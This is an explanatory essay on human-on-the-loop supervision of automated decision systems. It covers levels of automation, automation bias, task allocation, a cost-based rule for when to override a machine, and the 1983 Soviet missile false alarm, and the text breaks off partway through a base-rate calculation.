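# Human-on-the-loop supervision of automated decisions under uncertainty

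## What a human on the loop does

A human on the loop monitors a system that decides and acts by itself, and can step in to stop or overrule it. Examples include crews of automated air defence batteries, traders who run order-placing software, and bank staff who review automatic lending decisions. This arrangement is appealing because the machine works quickly and gets through more data than anyone could read, while a person can still object when a decision looks wrong. But that person must do very little for long stretches and then, at short notice, judge better than a machine that usually performs well.

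### In, on and out of the loop

If a program that trades shares for its owner proposes each trade and waits for approval, the owner is in the loop. If it trades immediately while the owner watches the orders on a screen and can press a button to halt it, the owner is on the loop. An owner who only reads the results the next day is out of the loop.

Bonnie Docherty applied these three labels to weapons in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, and engineers use them for many other machines. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends approval before every action when decisions are far apart in time, as in planning a trajectory. A program that sends hundreds of orders a minute leaves no time for this, so its owner can watch it or leave it alone but cannot approve each order. For weapons, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*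 (2020) equates being on the loop with the ability to override a machine's action. From here on, "override" means a supervisor's act of stopping, reversing or replacing a machine's decision.

The border between "on" and "out" is less clear than the trading example suggests. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, places spam filters, automated credit decisions and fraud detectors on the loop, provided that people can override the decisions afterwards. By that test, a bank officer who reads yesterday's loan refusals may still be on the loop, because the bank can reverse a refusal. The share owner generally cannot take back yesterday's trades. The two cases differ in their intervention window, the time between the first sign of an error and the last moment when someone can prevent its harm. This window may last weeks for the officer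 but only seconds for the share owner.

### Supervisory control

The role predates the term "human on the loop." In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and skill, and nobody could yet build a robot that could work alone on the sea bed. Sheridan's compromise was supervisory control, in which a person gives a computer instructions from time to time and receives information back, while the computer reads the sensors and drives the motors.

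Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, divided the supervisor's work into planning, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring its execution, noticing when it fails or finishes, intervening, and learning from experience. For the share owner, planning means choosing what the program may trade and how much it may lose, and teaching means turning those choices into settings, so a good part of the supervision happens before the first trade. Monitoring and intervening come after that, and learning covers whatever the owner changes before the next session. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, compared the supervisor to a manager of a human subordinate and added diagnosing failures to the list.

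A human on the loop can intervene in several ways. In the late 1970s, T. L. Brooks was developing a remote manipulator at MIT called SUPERMAN, whose operator could interrupt a running program in two ways. Pulling on the control arm gave the operator immediate manual control, and pressing a stop button froze all action until the operator signalled what to do next. When the operator took manual control, the control arm and the remote arm were often in different positions, and the system had to reconcile them first.

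In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) treats intervention as a temporary exception, after which the machine resumes. The share owner might pause the program during a central bank announcement, trade by hand for an hour, or tighten one threshold for the day. Herrmann extends the idea from continuous control, such as parking a car, to separate decisions, such as whether to reorder goods for a warehouse. Herrmann argues that if the supervisor has to intervene repeatedly, the organisation should reconfigure or replace the system.

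### The ten-step scale

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten ways of splitting a decision between a person and a computer. Later writers usually shorten the original three-page table to ten lines. The table below applies them to the share program. The right-hand column is an interpretation, and its entries for steps 8 and 9 are debatable.

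| Step | What the program does | Where the owner stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | In the loop |
| 2 | Lists every possible trade | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one trade | In the loop |
| 5 | Places the suggested trade if the owner approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the owner a limited time to veto, then places the trade | On the loop |
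| 7 | Places the trade, then always reports it | On the loop |
| 8 | Places the trade and reports it only if asked | On the loop while the owner keeps asking |
| 9 | Places the trade and reports it only if the program so decides | Mostly out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the owner | Out of the loop |

The important change is between steps 5 and 6. If the owner is away and doesn't respond, the trade is blocked at step 5 but goes ahead at step 6. The owner has even less control at step 7, where they can only reverse a trade already made or prevent the next one.

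The scale has drawn much criticism, partly for how people have used it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) that the original table covered "a single elemental decisive step", whereas later authors applied it to whole systems and teams. Sheridan remarked that readers had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form an ordered scale. A program that only lists options ranks near the bottom, but if it filters the list and the owner has no other source, it may have most of the control over the choice. They also note that in one of the original descriptions the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but the accompanying list of functions contains no stop function.

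*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) raises the different objection that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. It proposes rating automation and human control separately, and recommends a high level of both. The share program could run entirely by itself and still leave its owner firmly in charge if it had tight limits, a readable display and a working stop button. That seems right, and it means we can infer little about the quality of the supervision from a step number.

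### Risk, uncertainty and the reason for a supervisor

The usual argument for keeping a person on the loop relies on the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Risk means that the probabilities are known. A roulette wheel with 37 pockets pays 35 to 1 on a single number, so the casino keeps on average 1/37 of the money staked, about 2.7 per cent, and nobody needs to decide which bets to honour. Under uncertainty the probabilities are unknown, and in the harder cases nobody has even listed the possible events. The share owner may have ten years of records showing how often an ordinary trade loses money, but no records show how likely it is that a government will close the exchange next month, or that a software update will make the program read prices as quantities.

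When the probabilities are known, designers can usually write down the right response in advance. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a computer will make a fully specified decision faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria. A supervisor adds little to such decisions. But written procedures cannot cover every possibility, and organisations expect the operator to fill the gaps.

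The argument for human supervision assumes that people do better than machines in cases the program doesn't cover. Herrmann reports that this assumption is common ground in human-centred AI, at least for ambiguous cases and those with too little information. It is not obviously true, since a person who has never met an event has no data on how often it happens either. But the person may be able to notice that the program was not built for the situation, and to choose the less harmful mistake, such as halting trade for ten minutes to look. Much of the work on dividing tasks between machine and supervisor, and on when an override is justified, starts from the hope that people can do this.

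### Why monitoring is hard

Bainbridge's paper on process plants and flight decks describes ironies of automation, cases in which automation enlarges the problem it was meant to remove. Designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a year may now perform like an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than average. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

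Operators also struggle to stay attentive. Citing Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms help, but someone must notice when an alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a written log is of limited help, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a tank leaks slowly, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further to hold the level, and the reading stays normal until the valve can open no more. By the time the reading changes, the operator has lost most of the time available to intervene.

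An attentive supervisor may still lack situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from an automatic system in seconds has no time for this and acts on minimal information. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the "out-of-the-loop performance problem", the subject of a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris. It can affect a supervisor who is formally on the loop and has full authority to intervene.

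Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss or discount evidence against it. It produces errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's bad advice. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people performing a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the subjects were 80 student volunteers, and the half who had the aid had a far lower response rate than those who relied on their instruments alone.

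The participants were students using a basic simulator, so the size of the effect may be different for professionals. A related report, *Automation*, found that the aid modestly improved performance on events where it made no error. Whether such an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does, and under uncertainty nobody knows how often it will fail.

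Training, clearer procedures and better displays are the standard responses. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's criticism to these too, arguing that the human factors profession's remedies can add to the problem they address.

### Whether there is a loop at all

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the whole vocabulary of loops. They accept that Sheridan's undersea robots had a loop, since information travelled from the sensors to a controller, instructions travelled back to the motors, and a person could join that circuit. They argue that a typical decision system has no return path. Data about a loan applicant come from many places, and nobody expects the decision to flow back to each of them. The phrase "in the loop" also has an everyday sense, in which a colleague receives information and normally need not act,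 whereas a control loop exists to change what happens next. A firm can therefore advertise a human in the loop when it has only given someone a screen to look at. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, on the model of greenwashing.

Usage varies by field. The aviation safety magazine HindSight (2024) reserves "in the loop" for direct control of the machine, a stricter requirement than a weapons lawyer or a software engineer would apply.

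The objection is stronger for some systems than for others. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so its decision system has no circuit in any useful sense. The share program is closer to Sheridan's robots because its orders change its holdings and sometimes the price, and it receives both as data before placing the next order. An air defence system that tracks a target by radar after firing at it is closer still.

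Even for the bank, "on the loop" means only that a person could intervene but does not have to, which Wilson and colleagues give as the usual meaning. The decision takes effect unless somebody objects. The phrase does not specify what that person can see, how long they have to intervene or whether an objection would change anything, and laws that require human oversight have to specify these points separately.

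## How the work is divided between machine and supervisor

A person who can object to a decision is useful only if they do some part of the work better than the machine. Engineers have tried to identify that part since the 1950s. This section describes three of their schemes, which together give the supervisor roughly three jobs: judging when a decision is unreliable, limiting the damage in advance, and recognising situations that the designers did not foresee. The schemes do not specify when a supervisor should overrule the machine, which depends on error rates, the consequences of errors, and whether there is time to intervene.

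### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report for the US National Research Council on the future of air traffic control. It included 11 statements comparing people with the machines of the day. The table paraphrases these statements as reprinted in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011).

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
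|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deduction and calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

Taken literally, the list means that designers should automate the tasks in the right-hand column and leave the rest to people. Later writers called the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

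Some entries on Fitts's list are out of date. Fitts and his nine co-authors reported that nobody had built a machine that reasons inductively, which machine learning now does routinely, though they warned that they could not foresee what future machines would do. The list also has a logical difficulty, which the psychologist James Reason described as a paradox in 1987. If someone can describe a task exactly, a machine should do it, so people are left with the tasks nobody can describe. Fitts had already conceded in 1962 that failing to build a machine for a task only shows how little we understand how people do it, and he called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

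Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, make what is now the main objection to the list. They argue that it treats people and machines as interchangeable parts, when automating a task changes the work that remains. A trader who hands order-placing to a program now reads a log of the program's orders, and gradually loses the feel for the market that came from placing them. Dekker and Woods would ask how to make people and machines "get along together" instead of who should do what.

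In reply, de Winter and Dodou argue that theories of cooperation never specify whether a designer should automate a particular function. They also show that the 1951 report was more careful than its reputation suggests. It advised "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they break down, and recommended that human tasks be active. The two sides are closer on supervision than their dispute suggests. A human on the loop spends most of the time monitoring, which is not among the six human strengths on the list.

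### Four functions with separate settings

Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale gives one number for a whole decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead divides the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and gives each its own level of automation. A share-trading program might collect prices and calculate forecasts with no human help, suggest a trade for its owner to approve, and then place the order automatically. Its level of automation would be moderate for deciding and high for the other three functions.

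Separate settings for each function are useful because the functions respond differently to automation. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) review the research in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* and conclude that automating information gathering, analysis or action brings more benefit and fewer problems than automating the decision. Automated gathering can improve a person's situation awareness, while automated decisions tend to reduce it. When the stakes are high, Parasuraman and colleagues recommended low to moderate automation of both deciding and acting, because of the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

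This is awkward for on-the-loop supervision, which by definition automates the decision. Organisations choose it anyway, often because they have too many decisions for people to make one by one. Irons and colleagues regard this as perhaps the strongest reason to automate. Under the model, such an organisation can still choose how to handle the other functions. The share owner could, for example, keep choosing which signals the program uses, and so stay familiar with the analysis even though the program decides.

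The model's weak point is its account of the operator, which is based on a theory of how people process information. In a reply to the automation researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They report a "frustrating discrepancy" between the predictions and real life. A control room operator may start from a hunch, ask a colleague, remember last week's faulty sensor and only then look at the data. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that the model should also include teamwork and trust. If they are right, designers can use the four functions to describe a system but should not rely on them to predict how well its supervisor will perform.

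### Sorting tasks by uncertainty

In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) starts from the kind of thinking a task needs. Cummings adds expertise to the engineer Jens Rasmussen's categories of skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour, and argues that as uncertainty rises, the advantage shifts from the computer to the person.

| Kind of task | Example from flying | Role of the machine |
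|---|---|---|
| Skill | Holding altitude, heading and airspeed | Best candidate for automation, if the sensors are reliable |
| Rule | Finding and following the procedure for an engine warning | Possible candidate, if the rules are well tested |
| Knowledge | Choosing between a nearby airport and a river after losing the engines | Organises and filters data for the person |
| Expertise | Handling failures under very different conditions | Assists as a teammate |

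How much of a task a machine can handle depends on the uncertainty involved as well as the kind of task. Driving is a skill, and mining companies run driverless trucks day and night. These trucks repeat their routes so exactly that engineers have to program in variation to keep them from wearing ruts in the road. But a driverless car in 2014 had difficulty following a traffic policeman's hand signals because its sensors could not handle the uncertainty. A route planner can also apply its rules perfectly and still send a driver into a traffic jam it has no data about.

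Cummings distinguishes expertise from hours worked. A pilot who has flown thousands of hours without a failure is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same time. Supervisors of a reliable machine likewise have few failures to learn from.

Some evidence suggests that combining human and machine works. In one experiment that Cummings cites, an operator in charge of several search robots coached their planning software, and the results were up to 50 per cent better than those of the software alone. However, guiding the plan is a more active role than watching for mistakes.

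The main problem with the scheme is that a task can move from one row of the table to another. One reason is that technology improves. Cummings wrote that true expertise was "for now" beyond computers, and cited as a sign of immaturity an algorithm that recognised cats in unlabelled images with 15.8 per cent accuracy. Computer vision has improved greatly since then. The other reason is that uncertainty can change within seconds. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice disrupted the airspeed sensors, which gave the pilots false readings. Keeping the aircraft level, the easiest task in the table to automate, then required expertise that these pilots had not had the chance to acquire. A designer who assigns uncertain tasks to people has to make sure those people are prepared.

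Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, think some of the work will always stay with the human. They argue that a good commander sees what a situation calls for in a way that no rule-book can capture, and that if anyone could codify this ability, someone would probably have programmed it already. But they also describe how learning systems form patterns that no human wrote down, so a machine may not need a rule-book either. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, makes the narrower claim that in war, automation generally helps when information is good and the judgements are fairly predictable, while people are needed to make sense of new and ambiguous circumstances. Both papers argue from theory and military thought and do not test people against machines. The boundary between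 human and machine work is an empirical question, and it will differ between tasks and over time.

### Metacognition

Metacognition means assessing how reliable one's own or the machine's judgement is, and acting on that assessment. Fiedler, Ackerman and Scarampi call it the "top manager" of cognitive functioning. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) divides it into monitoring, such as noticing how sure one feels, and control, such as deciding to check before acting. A supervisor who feels uneasy about an order but lets it through unchecked is monitoring without exercising control.

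Cohen, Freeman and Wolf (1996), in *Metarecognition in time-stressed decision making*, built a model of this process from the decisions of naval officers. They call it the recognition/metacognition model, and its steps are to recognise, critique and correct. Suppose an officer sees a fast boat heading straight for the ship and recognises the start of an attack. The officer first considers whether more thought is worthwhile, which depends on how long the ship can safely wait and how bad a mistake would be. If there is time, the officer works out which evidence supports the conclusion, and then looks for three kinds of weakness:

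- The account may be incomplete, because nobody has checked where the boat came from.
- It may contain a conflict, since an attacker would probably not have its lights on.
- It may depend on something unreliable, such as the assumption that the boat's crew heard the radio warning.

The officer can respond to a missing fact by looking for it, to a conflict by trying to explain it, and to an assumption by dropping it and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The officer then critiques the revised account in the same way, and stops when the account seems good enough or when waiting becomes too dangerous.

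Some research on experts is consistent with this account. In 1993 Serfaty found that experienced Army planners did not produce plans faster than less experienced ones. The experienced planners saw the situation as more complex, were less confident in their solutions and wanted more time. If expertise were only pattern matching, one would expect the reverse. The finding does not show that the extra thought produced better plans.

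A supervisor can ask the same questions about a machine's decision: what data the program lacked, whether anything contradicts its conclusion, and which input might be wrong. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2025) describe how a machine could do this for itself by seeking missing inputs, choosing between conflicting strategies, and checking results for absurdity. They judged in May 2025 that AI systems were particularly poor at such things. That may change, so a better reason for having a human supervisor is that they can check the machine independently. If a faulty update makes the share program read prices as quantities, its confidence estimate uses the same faulty numbers, but the owner can look at a different screen.

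That independence can weaken over time. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues argue that a chatbot's fluent, agreeable answers may make people who use it repeatedly more confident but no more accurate, and that these people are unlikely to notice. They propose deciding on checks beforehand and scaling them to the stakes, for instance by requiring a delay before any major decision. They also set out a research agenda, but the effect of their proposal on supervisors of automated systems is unknown.

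### Limits, layers and plans

Supervisors do much of their best work before the machine starts, when they set risk limits. A risk limit is a bound on what the system may do or lose, such as a maximum position or a permitted firing zone. The share owner cannot predict which fault will occur or when, but can forbid the program to hold more than £50,000 of any one share. This restricts the damage whether the cause is a software fault, a false price or a bad forecast.

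Measures like this are common in otherwise dissimilar fields. For *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, Gutfraind (2023) interviewed specialists in counter-terrorism and electrical engineering and found that they used remarkably similar methods, then collected more than 110 strategies from books, articles and interviews, keeping those used in at least two fields. The largest groups are 42 formal methods, such as tracing the consequences of a possible fault, and 39 structural ones, which build protection into a system or organisation. Ten reactive strategies are for detecting and containing an event once it begins. The remaining groups cover adversaries, decisions in several stages, and ways of profiting from uncertainty.

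Most of these strategies do not require estimating the probability of a particular event. Gutfraind gives an example from investing, where people who divided their money equally among the available assets, a crude rule that avoids estimation errors, did better than those who estimated each asset's performance from limited data.

Layered defence places several barriers in a row, so that a fault has to get past all of them. The share program might have a price check on each order, a limit on its holdings and a limit on the day's loss. If each barrier misses one fault in ten, and the misses are independent, all three together miss one in a thousand. But if all three use the same price feed, a false price may get past them together, and the combined miss rate could be close to one in ten. Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would hardly help. The owner would do better to base one of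 the limits on a separate source, such as the broker's record of the account.

Stopping the share program leaves the owner holding whatever it has bought, so a contingency plan should specify who may sell the shares, how to reach the broker, and what conditions must be met before the program restarts. Some responses can also be automatic. Gutfraind lists containment systems that stop damage from spreading without waiting for a person. Markets use order limits for this purpose, along with kill switches, which halt all of a system's activity at once.

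To choose among strategies, Gutfraind suggests a grid with the possible harms as rows and the controls as columns. The designer marks which control covers which harm, then looks for the cheapest set of controls that covers every harm. An empty row means that no control covers that harm. The grid can only contain harms that someone has thought of, so broad limits are still valuable for the others.

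The catalogue shows that people use these strategies in several fields, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of results with and without them. Setting limits also requires judgement. If the owner sets the maximum position at £500, the program can hardly trade, and at £5 million the limit protects nobody. The owner can choose a figure between these without forecasting the next crisis, but has to decide how much they can afford to lose.

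### Intuition

Intuition is fast judgement by recognising a pattern learned from experience, without explicit reasoning. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the best-known account of it, the model of recognition-primed decisions, which appears in *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993). In this model, an experienced fire commander recognises the type of fire, and with it what to look for, what should happen next and what usually works. The commander then imagines carrying out that first option, rather than comparing a list of options. If it seems to work, the crew does it; if it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it or imagines another. If the fire doesn't behave as expected, the commander has a reason to think again.

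Cummings describes how the captain and the automation divided the work when a US Airways jet landed on the Hudson River in 2009. The captain ran a quick mental simulation and chose the river over a nearby airport. Automation helped by trimming the aircraft and calculating the ideal gliding speed.

Not all intuition deserves such trust. Klein had spent much of his career promoting expert intuition, and Daniel Kahneman had long run experiments in which intuitive judgement was commonly wrong, but when they worked together they found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with feedback. People can feel just as certain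 when their intuition is worthless, so certainty is not a reason to trust it.

These conditions create a problem for Cummings's scheme, which relies on intuition most where uncertainty is highest. Nobody can learn regularities in an environment that has none. The two views are compatible only when a situation is new to the machine but has a structure that the person knows. Losing both engines just after take-off is extremely rare, but aircraft glide in regular ways that pilots learn. A sudden change in a government's trade policy may offer the share owner no such structure, and the owner would then have little reason to trust a hunch about it.

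Supervisors also need intuition about the machine itself, but getting enough practice and feedback to develop it is hard. If a program makes one serious mistake a year, its supervisor would need decades to see enough of them to learn the signs. Overriding a decision can also prevent the supervisor from finding out whether it was wrong, just as a lender who refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the borrower would have repaid it. Simulated failures could provide the practice if they resemble real ones.

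### When to override

When a supervisor doubts a decision, whether to overrule it depends on the probability that it is wrong and the loss from each possible mistake. Let *a* be the loss from overruling a correct decision, *b* the loss from letting a wrong one stand, and *p* the probability that the decision is wrong. Assume that overruling a wrong decision prevents the whole loss.

Overriding is a mistake only if the machine was right, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *a*. Leaving the decision alone is a mistake only if the machine was wrong, so its expected cost is *p* × *b*. Overriding is cheaper when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, which gives the rule:

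override when *p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 9, the threshold is 10 per cent, so the supervisor should override the machine whenever its chance of error is above that, even if it is probably right. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent.

Estimating *p* is harder. Take a supervisor who feels a doubt about 80 per cent of wrong decisions and 10 per cent of right ones. Psychologists call the ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity, and have measured it in experiments. The chance that a doubted decision is wrong also depends on the base rate, which is how often the machine errs overall, so it need not be 80 per cent. The table shows 1,000 decisions by two machines, with a supervisor who overrides the machine whenever they feel a doubt.

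| | Machine errs 1% of the time | Machine errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 10 | 50 |
| Doubts about wrong decisions | 8 | 40 |
| Doubts about right decisions | 99 | 95 |
| Chance of error, given a doubt | 8/107, or 7.5% | 40/135, or about 30% |
| Harm prevented, at 9 units each | 72 | 360 |
| Cost of needless overrides, at 1 unit each | 99 | 95 |
| Net result | Loss of 27 | Gain of 265 |

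The supervisor is equally good at telling right decisions from wrong ones in both columns. But with the better machine, the chance of error after a doubt is below the 10 per cent threshold, so following every doubt does more harm than good. Following every doubt breaks even when the machine's error rate is 1 in 73, or about 1.4 per cent. As a machine improves, its supervisor therefore needs stronger evidence before overriding it. In the first column, reducing needless doubts from 10 to 5 per cent of right decisions would turn the loss of 27 into a gain of 22.5.

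Often the supervisor has a third choice, which is to check. With the better machine, 107 doubts lead to 72 units of prevented harm, or about 0.67 per doubt. A check that reliably settles the question is worth making if its own downside is smaller than that. This connects the recognise, critique and correct model to the override rule, because a doubt that is too weak to justify an override may still justify another minute's thought.

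The rule requires numbers that a supervisor under uncertainty may not have. In *Critical Thinking in Tactical Decision-Making*, Freeman (1998) similarly objects that classical decision theory demands a complete model at the start, with fixed probabilities and preferences, and so discourages people from changing their understanding as events develop. That is a fair warning against calculating *p* to a decimal place during an emergency, but a supervisor can also work backwards from the rule. The share owner may not know how often the program errs this morning, but can ask whether it is likely to err more than one time in 73. It may not on an ordinary day, but it quite possibly does an hour after a major software update, and then the same faint doubt justifies stopping the program.

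### Enough time and enough people

An override that would be right in principle may still be impossible. The first test is whether the supervisor can detect the problem, diagnose it and act within the intervention window. Suppose the share program begins sending faulty orders at a rate of 300 a minute. If the owner needs 20 seconds to notice, 40 to work out what is wrong and 5 to press the stop button, the program will have sent 325 orders before it stops. Whether this is acceptable depends on the size of the orders and whether the owner can reverse them. Wood and Rebera give high-frequency trading as a case where no human is fast enough to intervene.

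A system that fails this test needs limits that act automatically. Designers may also be able to shorten one of the three steps. An alarm speeds up detection, and a rule of "stop first, then investigate" lets the supervisor act before diagnosing the problem, though it causes more needless stops. By the override rule, those extra stops are justified when stopping does little harm compared with the harm it could prevent.

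The second test is whether the available staff have enough time to review every decision properly. If a bank's system makes 120 lending decisions an hour and a proper review takes five minutes, reviewing them all takes 600 minutes of work every hour, which requires ten people working without breaks. With three people, the bank can give each decision 90 seconds or review 36 of the 120 properly.

Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a finite resource, which is a good way to look at the bank's choice. Ninety seconds may be too short to notice what is missing from an application. If so, the reviewers would doubt fewer than 80 per cent of the wrong decisions, or more than 10 per cent of the right ones, and the machine's error rate would have to be higher before their overrides did more good than harm. Reviewing 36 decisions an hour properly avoids this problem, but the other 84 customers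 then get a decision nobody has reviewed, so the bank has to choose the 36 carefully.

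## The Soviet missile alarm of September 1983

The best-known case of a person overruling a machine under uncertainty occurred in a bunker south of Moscow, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system signalled that the United States had launched nuclear missiles at the Soviet Union. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. How much his judgement mattered depends on what they would otherwise have done and how likely a real attack was in the first place.

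### The night of 26 September

The Soviet Union already had a ring of ground radars that could detect incoming warheads as they rose above the horizon. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), these gave the leadership up to 15 minutes to decide what to do. The satellites, which joined the warning system that same year, watched American missile fields for the infrared light of rocket exhaust and could extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes. Petrov's centre had the job of validating their alerts and forwarding them to the main warning command.

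In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov describes sitting frozen for a few seconds in front of a red screen with the word "launch" on it. The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later it showed a second launch, then a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike". No rule fixed how long Petrov could think, but every second he took left the leadership with less time. He phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he was right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded. Since a missile needed about 30 minutes to arrive from the United States, he probably made the call within about seven minutes of the first siren.

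Forden and colleagues suggest sunlight reflected off clouds as the likely cause. That night one of the satellites, Cosmos 1382, was in line with the sun and the main American missile base, in Montana. The designers had chosen a grazing view of the earth so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, high clouds above the base could reflect sunlight straight into the sensors, and as more clouds caught the light, the system counted more launches. Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, but it agrees with what Petrov told Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War*, about the findings of a six-month investigation.

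Accounts differ on what happened to the alert. The BBC says Petrov decided not to report the launches. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov later recalled its officers phoning him for more information. He was in the loop if the alert needed his validation, because he could have blocked it by doing nothing, but on the loop if it was sent automatically, because he then had to object.

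Accounts of Petrov's motives also differ. He told Shuster in 2015 that he didn't want to be responsible for starting a third world war. In another interview that year, he said he had no time for such thoughts and had to decide how reliable the computer's information was (*Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50*, Los Angeles Times, 2015). He was speaking more than 30 years after the event, so his explanations deserve some caution.

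### How close it came to a launch

According to the BBC, a retaliatory strike would have been "almost certain" if Petrov had confirmed the attack. The nuclear strategist Bruce Blair, quoted on the website Bright Star Sound, said in 2000 that the incident was the closest the world had come to accidental nuclear war. But Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Los Angeles Times that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation in any case.

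The timing makes Dvorkin's view plausible. The radars would have detected a real attack about 15 minutes before impact. General Ivan Yesin, who worked at missile force headquarters in 1983, says in Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse* that Soviet leaders needed at least three or four minutes to reach a decision in exercises. That would have left up to 11 or 12 minutes to pass on the order and launch. Yesin was more worried about American Pershing missiles in Europe, which could reach Moscow in six to eight minutes, but the United States had not yet deployed them in September 1983.

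People who have time to wait may not use it. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior figures in the military, the intelligence services and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, that the West would launch a first strike that autumn under cover of a NATO exercise. Forden and colleagues also say it is unclear who had the authority to launch at the time. The alarm alone probably wouldn't have started a war, but a bad decision would have been more likely if Petrov had confidently confirmed it.

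### What the judgement consisted of

Petrov's judgment was partly intuitive. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* quotes him telling the reporter David Hoffman, "I had a funny feeling in my gut." Nobody had any experience of real nuclear attacks, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions a hunch about whether one was under way deserved little trust. A hunch about the equipment deserved more, because Petrov had helped to design and install the centre.

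Petrov's doubts about the computer were metacognition. The system was new, and Forden and colleagues write that the hardware had flaws and had been rushed into service. Petrov also trusted the alert less because it was rated "highest". He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and that he was not sure this was possible in the circumstances. He also judged his own certainty, putting the odds at only 50-50.

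Petrov's argument about numbers was ordinary reasoning about the enemy, rather than intuition or metacognition. He understood that the United States would begin a nuclear war only with a massive attack, and decided that nobody would start one with five missiles. The count of five came from the satellites, but he knew independently of them how a war would start. In terms of Cohen, Freeman and Wolf's model, he had found a conflict in the account.

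Only the lack of radar confirmation was independent evidence. Radar tracks solid objects and the satellite detected infrared light, so sunlight on a cloud could not cause a false detection in both. But this evidence was weak when Petrov used it, because ground radars would have shown nothing seven minutes after a real launch. The lack of a radar detection became informative only from about the fifteenth minute, well after his call.

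### How likely a real attack was

Whether Petrov should have believed the alert depends heavily on the base rate, here the chance of an attack on any given night. Nobody knows the true figures, so these are only illustrative. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was 1 in 100,000, 1 per cent of attacks would look like five missiles, and the chance of a false alarm of this kind was 1 in 1,000.

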